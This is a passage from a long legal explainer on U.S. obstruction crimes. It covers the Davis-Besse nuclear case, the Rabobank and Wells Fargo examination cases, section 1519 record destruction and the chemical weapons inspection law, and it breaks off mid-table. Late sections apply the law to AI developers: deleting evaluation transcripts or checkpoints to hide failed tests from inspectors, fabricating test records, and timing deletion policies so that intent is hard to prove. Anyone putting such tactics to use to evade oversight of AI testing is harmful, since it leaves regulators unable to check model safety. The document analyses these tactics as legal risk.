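Both men appealed to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, and both lost on 15 July 2010. Geisen admitted that statements in the letters were false but said he had believed them because he relied on colleagues with first-hand knowledge.

An appeals court reads the evidence in the government's favour and asks whether any rational jury could have convicted, rather than retrying the facts. Where a count listed several false statements, proof of one was enough. The trial judge had called Geisen's case "close", and the jury deliberated for three days before reporting that it was divided. It convicted him after the judge urged it to keep trying to agree.

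Gibbons found enough evidence that Geisen knew the truth. In 2000, Geisen had lifted the hold on restarting the reactor. In June 2001 he approved a memo saying that leaked boric acid had prevented a detailed inspection of the nozzles. Goyal had emailed him about the need to clean the head and the poor access to it. A former NRC investigator testified that Geisen had admitted watching the inspection videos in August 2001, before the first letter went out, which contradicted Geisen's own testimony in court. Geisen also had a motive, since his superiors badly wanted to avoid a winter shutdown. The case was strongest on the captions, because he had written them.

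Siemaszko argued that others had rewritten his drafts. Gibbons (2010), in *United States v. Siemaszko*, answered that some of his misleading wording survived into the first letter, that he saw later drafts, and that he persuaded Goyal to approve the letter, so a jury could find that he had caused the company to make the false statements. There was also direct evidence of what he knew. One colleague testified that Siemaszko had worried the NRC would count the nozzles on the videos, and Goyal recalled him explaining that "Licensing wanted 100 percent."

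The trial judge had also allowed Geisen's jury to convict on the basis of deliberate ignorance. Jurors could treat Geisen as knowing that the submissions were false or hid material facts if they were sure that he was aware of a high probability of this and had deliberately ignored it. The judge told them that carelessness, negligence or foolishness would not be enough.

Geisen objected that the deliberate ignorance instruction invited the jury to convict him for sloppy work. The Sixth Circuit warns trial judges to use the instruction sparingly for that reason. But Gibbons found evidence to support it. Geisen had finished his slide for 11 October before Siemaszko completed the nozzle table on which it was supposedly based. He wrote the captions from memory, by his own account, without consulting anyone who had carried out the inspections. The court added that any error would have been harmless,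 because jurors following their instructions would not have convicted on the basis of deliberate ignorance if the evidence did not support it, and there was enough evidence of actual knowledge.

This second argument depends on jurors distinguishing deliberate ignorance from negligence, and Geisen said they might not. He asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but it declined. In May 2011, though, the Court set out a general test for wilful blindness in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*. A person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Sixth Circuit had relied partly on how little effort Geisen made to check what he told the NRC. On its own, that lack of effort looks more like carelessness than a deliberate step to avoid the truth. It is harder to excuse his writing that staff had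 verified a deposit when he had no confirmed basis for saying so.

Judge Gilbert Merritt, dissenting in part, accepted that the evidence was sufficient but wanted a new trial because the jury never heard about an offer Geisen had refused. Before the indictment, prosecutors had offered him a deferred prosecution agreement if he admitted to knowingly causing false statements. The trial judge excluded this evidence, although four government witnesses testified about their own dealings with prosecutors. Merritt thought jurors might have taken the refusal as a sign of innocence, and the offer as a sign that Geisen was no guiltier than colleagues who escaped prosecution. The majority replied that accepting the offer could have ended Geisen's career, so his refusal was weaker evidence of innocence than Merritt supposed, and that exploring his reasons would have led to questions about private conversations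 with his lawyers.

The NRC's own case against Geisen had a different result. In January 2006 its staff barred him from licensed work for five years under the deliberate misconduct rule (NRC, 2006). A licensing board cancelled the order in August 2009, after his conviction. The commissioners upheld the board on 27 August 2010 (NRC, 2010), six weeks after the Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions.

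This is surprising at first, since an agency normally needs less proof than a prosecutor. The reason may be that the jury did not specify whether it had found actual knowledge or only deliberate ignorance, while the NRC's deliberate misconduct rule refers to information that the person "knows" to be incomplete or inaccurate. In *Staff Requirements* (2010), the commissioners asked for a review of how NRC enforcement and criminal prosecutions affect each other. Siemaszko had settled with the NRC and accepted a ban until April 2010 (NRC, *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case*).

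### What the resident inspectors had seen

Davis-Besse had two resident inspectors during the refuelling shutdown of spring 2000 (NRC, 2000). Peter Mainhardt, an engineer who examined the outside of the head that year, photographed red and brown boric acid streaming from the openings. He said he gave the photographs and a written report to his supervisors and the resident inspector. The inspector did not recall receiving the report, but GAO (2004) printed a picture of the rust and boric acid and stated in the caption that the resident inspector had been shown it.

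Such a picture was of limited use to anyone who did not know what it meant. Plant staff attributed the deposits to leaking joints above the head, a familiar problem at Davis-Besse, and the cracks at Oconee had not yet been discovered. Even so, the rust colour indicated that steel was corroding. GAO concluded that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed them on. The NRC also regarded the plant as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Bell (2004) noted in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that NRC management had itself called the agency's work during the 2000 shutdown an "institutional failure".

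By the autumn of 2001 the significance of boric acid on a reactor head was well known, but the people deciding whether Davis-Besse could keep running were at NRC headquarters in Maryland, reading FENOC's letters. A resident inspector could not see the head until the next shutdown. Someone would have had to remember the previous year's photographs and send them to headquarters. Hiser testified that when he reviewed the tapes in 2002, he saw far more boric acid than the company had led the NRC to expect.

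Siemaszko argued that he could not have concealed the photographs because the resident inspector already had them. Gibbons rejected this, holding that a jury could still treat leaving them out of the company's letter as concealment, especially alongside the letter's other understatements. A company therefore cannot assume that showing something to a resident inspector excuses omitting it when the regulator's headquarters later asks.

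## Corrupt obstruction of a bank examination

The Davis-Besse charges rested on letters and meetings in which someone told the NRC something untrue or hid something it had asked about. When the regulator is examining a bank, prosecutors can also use section 1517, which makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct the examination or attempt to do so. The section does not mention statements. Congress passed it in November 1990, according to the U.S. Code's *Obstructing examination of financial institution* (2023).

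Consultants and customers of the bank can commit this crime, not just its staff. But section 1517 covers only examinations by federal agencies, so deceiving a state examiner who is acting alone would not breach it. An attempt is enough, so a banker who hides a file can be convicted even if the examiner finds another copy.

### When an examination is under way

Section 1517 does not define "examination". At a small bank, it may be obvious when an examination starts and ends, because the examiners arrive, do their review and leave. The largest banks have resident examiners, and one review can continue into the next without a clear break.

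Guilty pleas by Rabobank National Association, the Californian subsidiary of a Dutch bank, and Carrie Tolstedt, who ran retail banking at Wells Fargo, give some idea of how broadly the word "examination" applies. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2018), Rabobank agreed that OCC examiners conduct on-site reviews and provide "sustained supervision". The OCC began its annual examination of the bank's money-laundering controls in November 2012 and sent draft findings in February 2013. It then expanded the examination and interviewed more staff. The conspiracy that Rabobank admitted took place in March and April, so an examination can continue after the examiners have written up their first conclusions.

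Tolstedt's case concerned a memo for a committee of Wells Fargo's board. She knew that the OCC would receive it during an examination, and that was enough for the charge. A document written for a bank's directors can therefore obstruct an examination if its author expects examiners to read it.

It is less clear whether a casual question is part of an examination. Suppose a resident examiner asks a loan officer in the lift about a struggling borrower when nobody is reviewing the bank's loans. A prosecutor could call the question part of that year's examination. The officer's lawyer could argue that an examination is a review with a defined subject, which is different from ongoing supervision. Neither plea settles this, since the OCC had an identifiable examination under way in both cases. The uncertainty matters less if the officer knowingly lies, because the false statements statute applies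 either way.

### What "corruptly" means

Section 1517 does not define "corruptly". In 1996 Congress defined the word in section 1515(b) of Title 18, but only for section 1505, the general crime of obstructing agency proceedings. There it means acting with an improper purpose, "personally or by influencing another", and includes making a misleading statement and withholding a document or other information.

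This definition would suit bank examinations well. A prosecutor can argue that the same word should mean the same thing in two neighbouring crimes that both protect agencies' inquiries. A defendant can answer that Congress wrote the definition six years after enacting section 1517 and could have extended it to that section, but did not.

Both pleas were in federal courts in California, where trial judges follow the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. The Ninth Circuit's *Corruptly*, a commentary for judges on instructing juries, warns that the word's meaning changes from statute to statute. It does not discuss section 1517, but it gives two meanings that a judge might borrow. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court required some consciousness of wrongdoing under a witness tampering statute. Under a statute on obstructing the tax authorities,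 the Ninth Circuit approved an instruction that the defendant must intend to secure an unlawful benefit for himself or someone else.

These tests usually lead to the same result. A banker who hides a file to escape a penalty knows that it is wrong, has an improper purpose and wants a benefit the law does not allow. If he hides the file only to spare a colleague embarrassment, he still meets the first two tests, but the unlawful benefit is harder to find. If he withholds it because a lawyer has wrongly told him that it is privileged, he probably isn't acting corruptly under any of the tests.

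Neither plea agreement defines "corruptly". The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Carrie L. Tolstedt* (2023) lists three elements: that the defendant obstructed an examination, that the agency had jurisdiction to conduct it, and that she "acted corruptly".

Regulators can also punish conduct that falls short of this crime. According to *Obstructing Bank Examinations Is a Costly Crime* (2018), a guide by the law firm K&L Gates, a bank faces a civil fine if it knowingly or with reckless disregard submits a false or misleading report on its financial condition. The fine can reach $1 million or 1% of the bank's assets, whichever is less, for each day the error stands. The guide also describes ten former officers of a small California bank who lied to regulators in person and left bad news out of required reports. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) banned all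 ten from banking for life. The three who cooperated paid fines averaging about $29,000, while the other seven paid an average of about $234,000.

### Obstruction without a false sentence

A banker can obstruct an examination without saying anything false. Terry Lee Church was the chief operating officer of the First National Bank of Keystone in West Virginia, which the OCC and the FDIC began investigating in June 1999. According to *United States v. Church* (2001), investigators asked for several types of record and received incomplete sets or nothing. That August, bank employees removed records and buried them with Church's help. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that investigators later recovered 370 boxes from a trench 100 feet long. The Fourth Circuit upheld her conviction under section 1517 in *Church*.

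Burying records is an extreme form of withholding. Section 1517 does not expressly require the legal duty to disclose that prosecutors normally need for a concealment charge. (Section 1519, on destroying records, did not exist until 2002.)

Bankers can also arrange what an examiner sees. K&L Gates describes a case in which U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay more than $610 million. The bank had capped the number of transactions its staff would review for money laundering, so that its controls appeared to work, and had hidden the cap from the OCC. A bank with such a cap can give examiners an accurate report showing no backlog, because it never opened most of the cases that would have been in the backlog.

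Steering is even subtler. A manager might send the examiner to the best-run branch, or keep an employee who knows about a problem out of the meeting. Rabobank's executives kept such an employee out, and then also lied.

### Rabobank's missing report

Rabobank's branches near the Mexican border took in large amounts of cash that the bank knew probably came from drug trafficking and organised crime. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. Rabobank had set its staff impossible targets for clearing alerts and exempted more than 1,000 "verified" customers from further review. It reported at least $368.7 million in suspicious transactions late or not at all.

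In July 2012 the bank hired a new executive, identified in the plea agreement as Executive D, to oversee its anti-money-laundering controls. She soon found that staff had stopped filing reports on customers they had already reported once, and she warned senior management. When the OCC's annual examination began that November, she presented much the same findings to the examiners. The bank then hired a consultant to assess its controls. The consultant found too few staff, poor training and large backlogs, and presented these findings to senior executives and the board by early February 2013.

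On 8 February the OCC sent its draft findings and said it might issue a cease-and-desist order, a formal command to stop unlawful practices. The order would have endangered a planned merger that was to create a bank with $16.7 billion in assets. Executive C, another senior executive, wrote to a colleague that he did not want to "risk others contradicting our findings" at an upcoming OCC meeting. He barred Executive D from the discussions and put her on leave three days later.

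Executives A and B took over. Executive A knew the regulator well, since she had been an OCC examiner and had herself identified weaknesses in Rabobank's controls before the bank hired her. On 15 March the bank sent the OCC a response stating, among other things, that its training had met its goals and that management had dealt properly with staffing problems. The OCC then asked for the consultant's work:

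| Date in 2013 | What the OCC wanted | What the bank told or gave the OCC |
|---|---|---|
| 21–22 March | The consultant's assessment report | The consultant had not completed an assessment, and the project had stopped before any report |
| 25 March | Whatever management had received, even if preliminary or partial | A harmless proposal for future improvements |
| 8 April | Any document from the assessment | The consultant had left nothing behind after its presentation, but the bank would try to get a copy |
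| 18 April | The same documents | The reports, with a letter playing down how many people had seen them |

Executives A and B both had copies of the report throughout. Before the first reply, Executive B had suggested telling the OCC that no "final report was issued", but saw the "obvious concern" that it would then ask for the draft. Afterwards, Executive C wondered how the examiner had heard of the assessment. Executive A replied that Executive D had mentioned it at a meeting with the OCC in February.

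In February 2018 the bank pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy, under section 371 of Title 18, to defraud the United States by impairing the OCC's work and to obstruct an examination in breach of section 1517. In May a judge sentenced the bank to two years' probation and a $500,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Rabobank NA Sentenced for Conspiring to Impair, Impede, and Obstruct Its Primary Regulator*. The bank also forfeited $368,701,259.

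The forfeiture exactly equaled the value of the suspicious transactions and had little to do with deceiving examiners. The fine for the conspiracy was about 0.1% of the total. The parties calculated a fine of $800,000 to $1.6 million under the federal sentencing guidelines, but the statute capped it at $500,000. The bank also paid the OCC a $50 million civil penalty. K&L Gates describes this penalty as additional, but the plea agreement let the bank subtract up to $50 million in payments to the OCC from the forfeiture, so the two sums may overlap.

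Rabobank's plea is weak evidence on whether someone can obstruct an examination without lying, because its executives made several plainly false statements. The agreed facts list the false response and the denials about the consultant's reports as the main aims of the conspiracy. But the Justice Department also treated the bank's punishment of two employees who had informed the OCC as part of the scheme. The bank dismissed Executive D that July, and Executive A demoted a manager about two weeks after the manager took her concerns to the OCC.

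### Carrie Tolstedt's memo

Tolstedt ran Wells Fargo's retail division, the Community Bank, from about 2007 to 2016. Staff under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts that customers did not need or had never authorised. She had known since at least 2004 that the division was dismissing employees each year for this kind of misconduct. The Los Angeles Times reported on the misconduct in late 2013.

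In May 2015 she helped to prepare a memo on sales practices for the board's risk committee, knowing that the OCC would also receive it. The memo left out two things:

- *The number of employees who had gone.* She knew that an average of at least 1,000 to 1,200 a year had lost their jobs, or resigned during an investigation, over sales misconduct.
- *How little the bank investigated.* She knew that the team responsible for finding misconduct looked into only a small part of the activity it considered a red flag. As of July 2014 it was investigating between one in 10,000 and one in 2,000 of the employees involved.

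With these figures, the OCC could have seen that the problem was large and that the bank's own monitoring would miss most of it. Tolstedt admitted that she had "corruptly obstructed" the examination by trying to minimise the scope of the misconduct.

Prosecutors charged Tolstedt directly under section 1517 with causing the memo to be "materially misleading and incomplete". The agreed facts do not identify a false sentence in the memo, a question from an examiner, or a rule requiring her to provide the figures. The charge comes close to enforcing a duty of completeness, but her omission was a crime only because of her purpose.

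Since she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether leaving figures out of a board memo is obstruction. At trial, her lawyers might have argued that every summary leaves something out and that examiners inside the bank were free to ask for the numbers. Prosecutors would have answered that she knew who would read the memo and wanted them to underestimate the problem.

The sentencing guidelines suggested 10 to 16 months in prison, and the plea agreement set 16 months as the maximum. Prosecutors asked for 12 months and argued that prison would deter other executives tempted to "skirt the truth", as Banking Dive reported. In September 2023 Judge Josephine Staton instead gave Tolstedt three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, with a $100,000 fine and 120 hours of community service. The judge agreed with the probation office that Tolstedt was not a danger to society,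 according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Wells Fargo Exec Avoids Prison Over Accounts Scandal* (2023). She also thought prosecutors had singled Tolstedt out, since they had charged no other Wells Fargo executive. American Banker's *No prison for Tolstedt in Wells Fargo scandal* called the sentence a major setback for prosecutors.

Tolstedt agreed to pay the OCC $17 million, 170 times her criminal fine, and accepted a ban from banking, as the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Wells Fargo Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty to Obstructing Bank Examination* notes. An administrative judge had paused the OCC's civil case in September 2020 because of the criminal investigation, according to an OCC order. Nearly eight years passed between the memo and the plea. Wells Fargo had paid $3 billion in 2020 over the sales practices.

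### Guarded answers and obstruction

Bank staff are more likely to give examiners slow, narrow or minimal answers than to bury records or mislead a board, which most will never do. Such answers can be innocent, and whether they become obstruction depends mainly on their purpose.

Suppose an examiner asks for a loan file and receives it three weeks later. If the only person who could find it was on holiday, nobody has committed a crime. If a manager held it back until the OCC had approved a merger, he has probably obstructed the examination, even though he eventually handed over every page. The examiner sees the same delay in both cases, so a prosecutor needs evidence of why the bank waited. Rabobank took four weeks to produce its consultant's reports. Even if its executives had only ignored the OCC's requests, the emails in which they hoped Executive D had not shared a draft would have suggested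 a motive.

A bank that reads a request narrowly is safest if it tells the examiner so. If Rabobank's consultant had produced only drafts and the OCC had asked for "the report", the bank could have replied that it had no final report and asked whether the examiner wanted the drafts. It could also have replied that "no final report was issued" and hoped that the examiner would give up. The second reply would be true, so a false statement charge would be doubtful after *Thompson*, but a prosecutor could rely on the bank's intent under section 1517. A bank that openly disputes the scope of a request, or says that it is withholding a privileged document, is in a much better position because the examiner knows what is missing. Rabobank could no longer read the request narrowly once the OCC had asked for anything "preliminary or partial".

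An instruction to volunteer nothing is the hardest of the three to judge. Suppose a manager tells her staff to answer examiners truthfully but not to raise anything the examiners have not asked about. Rabobank's plea agreement describes a bank's obligation as providing all requested materials and answering questions truthfully, which does not include volunteering information. The instruction therefore seems lawful if the manager only wants to stop staff from guessing about matters outside their work.

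The manager's position is worse if she knows that the examiner is looking for a particular problem and gives the instruction in order to hide it. The Ninth Circuit noted in 2002 that appeals courts disagreed on a similar question, whether the witness tampering statute covers persuading a witness merely to withhold information rather than to lie. The court later held that persuading a witness, without coercion, to use a legal privilege not to testify is not corrupt. That decision may not help the manager much, because an employee who keeps quiet about a backlog is not usually using a privilege.

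Section 1515(c) may give some protection to advice from the bank's lawyers. It exempts genuine and lawful legal services from all the obstruction crimes in its chapter, including section 1517, but only when they are provided in connection with or in anticipation of an "official proceeding". Whether a routine bank examination counts as an official proceeding is open to argument.

Executive C removed Executive D from the discussions because she might contradict the bank. That goes well beyond telling her to volunteer nothing, and it is much easier to call corrupt than a general preference for short answers. K&L Gates advises banks to train employees to be candid with regulators even when the bank's controls are working badly, and warns that the law forbids punishing employees for an honest report.

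## Destroying records before an inquiry begins

Terry Lee Church helped bury her bank's records about two months after investigators began work. Someone who destroys records before any examination starts is harder to prosecute under section 1517, because that crime requires an examination to obstruct. Section 1519 of Title 18 covers that person and applies in every industry.

To convict under section 1519, prosecutors must show that the person knowingly altered, destroyed, mutilated, concealed, covered up or falsified a "record, document, or tangible object", or made a false entry in one. They must also show that the person intended to "impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation or the "proper administration" of a matter. The matter must fall within the jurisdiction of a federal agency or be a federal bankruptcy case. The section also covers acts done "in relation to or contemplation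 of" such a matter, so it can apply to records destroyed before an inquiry begins.

### The shredding at Arthur Andersen

Congress wrote section 1519 after the collapse of Enron, a Houston energy trader that had hidden large debts from investors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron's books and also sold it advice. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002), gives the prosecutors' account of what followed. Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million on 16 October 2001, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began investigating six days later. The next day, Andersen partners in Houston ordered staff to destroy documents about Enron immediately, working overtime if necessary. Staff also purged hard drives and emails, and the destruction spread to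 offices in Portland, Chicago and London.

Existing criminal law covered this conduct poorly. Section 1512 punished anyone who corruptly persuaded other people to destroy evidence, but not someone who destroyed it themselves. The *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities*, the Justice Department's advice to prosecutors on the new law, called such a person the "individual shredder". Section 1505, the general crime of obstructing agency proceedings, did not require persuasion, but it applied only if a proceeding was pending. Prosecutors therefore charged Andersen with persuading its own employees to shred documents.

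A jury convicted Arthur Andersen in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), partly because the jury could convict without finding a link between the shredding and any particular official proceeding the firm had in mind.

By then Congress had passed section 1519 as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. An early version of the bill set the maximum sentence at five years and the committee raised it to ten, but the Congressional Record (2002) for 26 July gives the present maximum of 20 years.

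The Senate Judiciary Committee wanted the crime to cover informal government inquiries as well as formal ones, even if no proceeding was pending or imminent. Eight of its Republican members thought the words "proper administration" were too broad. They did not want the crime to cover people who destroy documents in the ordinary course of business, even if they have reason to believe the documents might tangentially relate to some future federal matter. Congress kept the words, so prosecutors can argue that a resident inspector's everyday work counts as the administration of a matter even when nobody is under suspicion.

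### False reports at a private prison

Marvin Wells was a lieutenant at a privately run prison in Queens, New York, that held federal prisoners. In April 2007 he repeatedly struck an inmate who had called a female officer "baby". The prison began an internal inquiry almost at once and told its officers to write down what they had seen. Wells and another officer, Stephen Rhodes, reported that nobody had used force. The Justice Department's inspector general did not open a federal investigation until several months later.

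The two defendants in *United States v. Gray* (Katzmann, 2011) argued that they had written to a private employer and had not known that a federal inquiry would follow. A federal appeals court upheld their convictions. Section 1519 does not mention an official proceeding, so the court refused to require the kind of link to one that the Supreme Court had demanded in the Andersen case. Prosecutors did not have to show that an investigation was pending, or even likely.

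The court also held that the prison's internal inquiry was a federal matter. The prison's contract with the US Marshals Service, part of the Justice Department, required the warden to report allegations of excessive force. The prison had also trained its officers to report uses of force truthfully. Wells received a year and a day in prison, which also covered his other crimes, and Rhodes received three years' probation. Both sentences were far below the maximum.

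The same reasoning could apply to an AI company's internal inquiry into a safety incident if a federal contract or regulation required the company to report such incidents. An embedded evaluator's questions might count as part of a federal matter for the same reason. Section 1519 is much less likely to apply if the evaluator works only for the company and reports to no agency.

Other appeals courts have read the section just as broadly. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the Third Circuit held in 2012 that a person can violate it without knowing that a matter is pending or that it is federal.

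### The student who feared the FBI

In September 2008 David Kernell, a student in Tennessee, guessed the answer to a security question, reset the password and got into the email account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for vice president. He posted the new password on an internet message board. He then cleared the history of one browser, uninstalled another, deleted pictures he had downloaded from the account, and ran a program that removed traces of deleted files. The next day he wrote on the same board that he had panicked about the FBI and "promptly deleted everything".

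Kernell argued that section 1519 was unconstitutionally vague. A criminal statute is too vague if ordinary people cannot understand what it prohibits, or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. He first argued that the sentence could be read so that the words "with the intent to impede" do not apply to the later phrase about contemplation. On that reading, anyone who knowingly deleted a file while thinking about a possible investigation would be a criminal.

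In *United States v. Kernell*, Cole (2012) accepted that the statute's grammar gave Kernell some basis for arguing that it could apply without an intent to obstruct, but rejected that reading. Courts presume that Congress meant to pass a constitutional law, and the Eighth Circuit had already held that prosecutors must prove this intent in every case. A person who honestly decides that old files are irrelevant to a foreseeable investigation and routinely discards them therefore commits no crime.

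Kernell also argued that the statute does not specify what a person must believe about the future investigation. The court answered that it is enough to believe that one might begin. Strangers on the message board claimed to have tipped off the FBI, but the court thought those claims were too unreliable to show that Kernell knew of an actual investigation. His own post, however, proved that he expected one, so the statute's wording was not vague as applied to him, even if it might be for someone else.

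According to *2 Modern Federal Jury Instructions-Criminal P 46.13* (2022), defendants have repeatedly challenged section 1519 as vague, without success. DeVries (2017) still argues that courts may be applying it without giving people fair notice. The answer in *Kernell* is most convincing when defendants have stated their motives. It gives less guidance to someone who deletes files for several reasons and is partly thinking of a possible inquiry.

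In a New York University law journal, Fails worries about how much discretion the statute gives prosecutors. His example is Lauren Stevens, a drug company lawyer whom prosecutors charged over her replies to the Food and Drug Administration. She had to stand trial before the court acquitted her.

### Why a fish is not a tangible object

In August 2007 an officer boarded John Yates's fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico and found 72 red grouper shorter than the legal minimum of 20 inches. He told Yates to bring them back to port. Yates had a crew member throw undersized fish overboard and replace them with other fish. A jury convicted him of destroying tangible objects under section 1519.

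The Supreme Court reversed that conviction by five votes to four in *Yates v. United States* (2015). Justice Ginsburg, writing for four of the five, held that a "tangible object" in section 1519 must be something people use to record or preserve information. She reasoned that the phrase follows "record" and "document" in a law about corporate fraud, which would be a strange place for Congress to hide a general ban on destroying physical evidence. Justice Alito agreed with the result on narrower grounds, including that the statute's phrase "makes a false entry in" cannot sensibly apply to a fish.

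Michael Oxley, one of the legislators the Act is named after, had sided with the fisherman. In *Brief for the Honorable Michael Oxley as Amicus Curiae*, he argued that Congress had passed the section to close loopholes in existing law.

Justice Kagan wrote for the four dissenters that a fish is plainly a tangible object. She was inclined to think section 1519 was a bad law because it was too broad and its penalties were too high, but she thought only Congress could fix it.

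### Logs, transcripts, messages and checkpoints

*Yates* does little to protect people who destroy AI development records, because most of those records exist to store information. A training log, which tracks settings, errors and measured performance while a model learns, is a record in the ordinary sense. So is an evaluation transcript, which shows a tester's prompts and what the model did in response.

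Section 1519 almost certainly covers chat messages between staff too. In *United States v. Giampietro*, prosecutors charged a defendant under that section with destroying text messages, chat conversations and social media accounts. A charge does not settle the law, but the Sixth Circuit upheld Kernell's conviction for deleting browser records and images. It also rejected his argument that the crime covers only records that someone is legally required to keep.

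Model checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), are a less certain case. A defendant could argue that a checkpoint is a product or a piece of machinery, and that it is evidence, as Yates's fish were, without being a record. But engineers save checkpoints to preserve the state of a model at a given moment, and an inspector can load one to find out what the model could do on that date. The drive that holds the checkpoint also stores information, so it seems to meet Ginsburg's test even if the file isn't a record. No appeals court seems to have decided the question.

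Section 1519 covers fabricating records as well as deleting them. The law firm Patterson Belknap's *Court of Appeals Affirms Conviction of Former Connecticut Governor* describes the case of John Rowland, in which the Second Circuit held that a person can breach the section by creating a document that is false from the start. An AI researcher who, to satisfy a federal inspector, invents a transcript of a safety test that never took place could therefore face the same charge as one who deletes a real transcript.

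### The same deletion with two different purposes

Suppose an AI company automatically deletes evaluation transcripts after 30 days because storage is expensive. Nobody at the company expects a federal inspection. Three months later, an inspector arrives and asks about a spring test whose transcript has been deleted. The loss may badly hamper the inspector, but the deletion is not a crime under section 1519 because nobody did it to obstruct anything.

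The Supreme Court was sympathetic to document retention policies in the Andersen case. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* quotes the Court's remark that companies adopt them partly to keep information from other people, "including the Government". The Court also said that a manager may tell staff to follow a valid policy "under ordinary circumstances" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2005). The Court was interpreting the witness tampering statute, which contains the word "corruptly", so these remarks do not automatically protect someone charged under section 1519. But the intent requirement in *Kernell* similarly protects a company that deletes transcripts only to save money.

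Suppose a federal agency announces on a Monday that an inspector will arrive in two weeks. On Wednesday the head of research shortens the deletion period to seven days and tells a colleague that the inspector should not see last month's tests. That night the software deletes three weeks of transcripts, using the same automatic process as before.

The head of research has probably committed the crime, because she knowingly caused the deletion, meant to keep the transcripts from the inspector, and expected a federal matter. She can be guilty even though the inspector had not yet asked for anything. Finding a backup copy would not necessarily clear her, since the jury in *Gray* was told that prosecutors need not prove that the obstruction worked. The engineer who changed the setting on her instructions is not guilty, because he or she believed that the company wanted to save money and did not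 share her intent.

Deleting files shortly before an inquiry can be evidence of intent to obstruct it, but is not a crime without that intent. If the finance department had approved the seven-day limit in January, to take effect that same Wednesday, the company would have committed no crime by deleting the same files that night. It would still be wise to postpone the change, because a jury might not believe the explanation.

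The case is harder when a manager wants a damaging transcript gone and leaves the 30-day policy alone, knowing that the transcript will expire on Friday. Section 1519 lists things a person does to a record, and it is unclear whether letting software delete the record is one of them. A prosecutor could argue that he knowingly used the policy to destroy the transcript, and that circumstances stopped being ordinary once the agency announced its inspection. Lawyers usually advise companies to suspend automatic deletion at this point, a step called a legal hold.

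*Document Destruction after Enron* proposes that courts borrow a test from civil cases about lost evidence. Courts would then punish people who destroy documents when a federal investigation is foreseeable, but not people who follow a reasonable deletion programme when none is foreseeable.

### Retention rules when the inspector is always there

This test works poorly at a firm with an on-site regulator, because an inquiry is always foreseeable. An engineer who deletes old chat messages knows that the inspector down the hall could ask about any of them tomorrow. If foreseeability were enough for liability, she could never safely delete anything. Under *Kernell*, she can delete messages if she does not intend to obstruct the inspector, so a case against her would depend almost entirely on proving her intent.

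Kernell wrote down his motive, and so did Rabobank's executives when they discussed what to tell the OCC. A more careful manager could set a seven-day deletion period in a quiet month, give cost as the reason, and never mention the inspector. Even if the real reason was to hide failed tests from the inspector, a prosecutor would struggle to prove it. Section 1519 is therefore better at punishing a sudden purge than at preserving useful records. It also doesn't require anyone to create records, so it doesn't reach a company that never saves its evaluation transcripts.

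A retention rule specifies which records a firm must keep and for how long, so a regulator can find a breach without proving that anyone wanted to obstruct an inspection. The nuclear completeness rule depends on such rules, since it requires accuracy in the records that the NRC tells plants to keep. Alongside section 1519, Congress passed a retention rule for auditors, section 1520 of the U.S. Code, which requires accountants who audit companies that issue securities to keep their working papers for five years. A knowing and wilful breach can bring up to ten years in prison. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought that if Andersen had been under such clear requirements, "countless documents might have been saved from the shredder".

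The Congressional Budget Office expected the auditors' retention rule to add little cost because the accounting industry already kept such papers for seven years. Keeping model checkpoints could cost far more. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Saving it every hour during a 90-day training run would fill more than four petabytes, not counting the extra data needed to resume training.

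The eight Republican senators similarly feared that auditors would have to fill warehouses with immaterial documents. Congress set a fixed retention period for working papers and let the SEC decide which other records auditors had to keep. A rule for AI developers could follow the same pattern by requiring them to keep evaluation transcripts, training logs and the checkpoints they tested or released, while letting them delete the thousands of intermediate checkpoints on a published schedule.

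Chat messages are the hardest records to cover with a retention rule. Most are trivial, but an engineer may mention in one that a test looked wrong and never write it anywhere else. A regulator could require companies to keep messages in channels devoted to safety testing and incidents, and to suspend deletion elsewhere when an inspector asks. Staff could still move a sensitive conversation to another channel or have it in person. If they did so to hide a problem, a retention rule limited to the designated channels would not preserve the conversation, and section 1519 would not apply if nobody recorded it.

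## Impeding international inspectors under the chemical weapons law

The laws on nuclear plants, banks and records protect inquiries by American agencies. Some chemical plants in the United States are also inspected by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks whether countries comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention binds governments rather than companies. For example, a company in Texas might make phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War and now used to make plastics. If the plant's manager turns the inspectors away, the United States may be in breach of the treaty, but the OPCW cannot fine the company.

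The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* made the treaty's requirements duties under U.S. law. Plants that handle certain chemicals must keep records and report to the government. OPCW inspectors may enter plants the treaty covers, and anyone who wilfully impedes them can be fined or imprisoned.

### Short visits with an American escort

The inspectors come for a few days at most plants and then leave, so staff never get to know them as they would a resident inspector. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sets out the limits in BIS's *Part 716*. They depend on which of the Convention's three lists, called schedules, a chemical appears on:

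| Type of site | Yearly amount that makes a site open to inspection | Notice of a routine visit | Maximum length | Maximum number of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin and ricin | More than 100 grams | 24 hours before inspectors reach the country | Set by agreement for each site | The OPCW decides |
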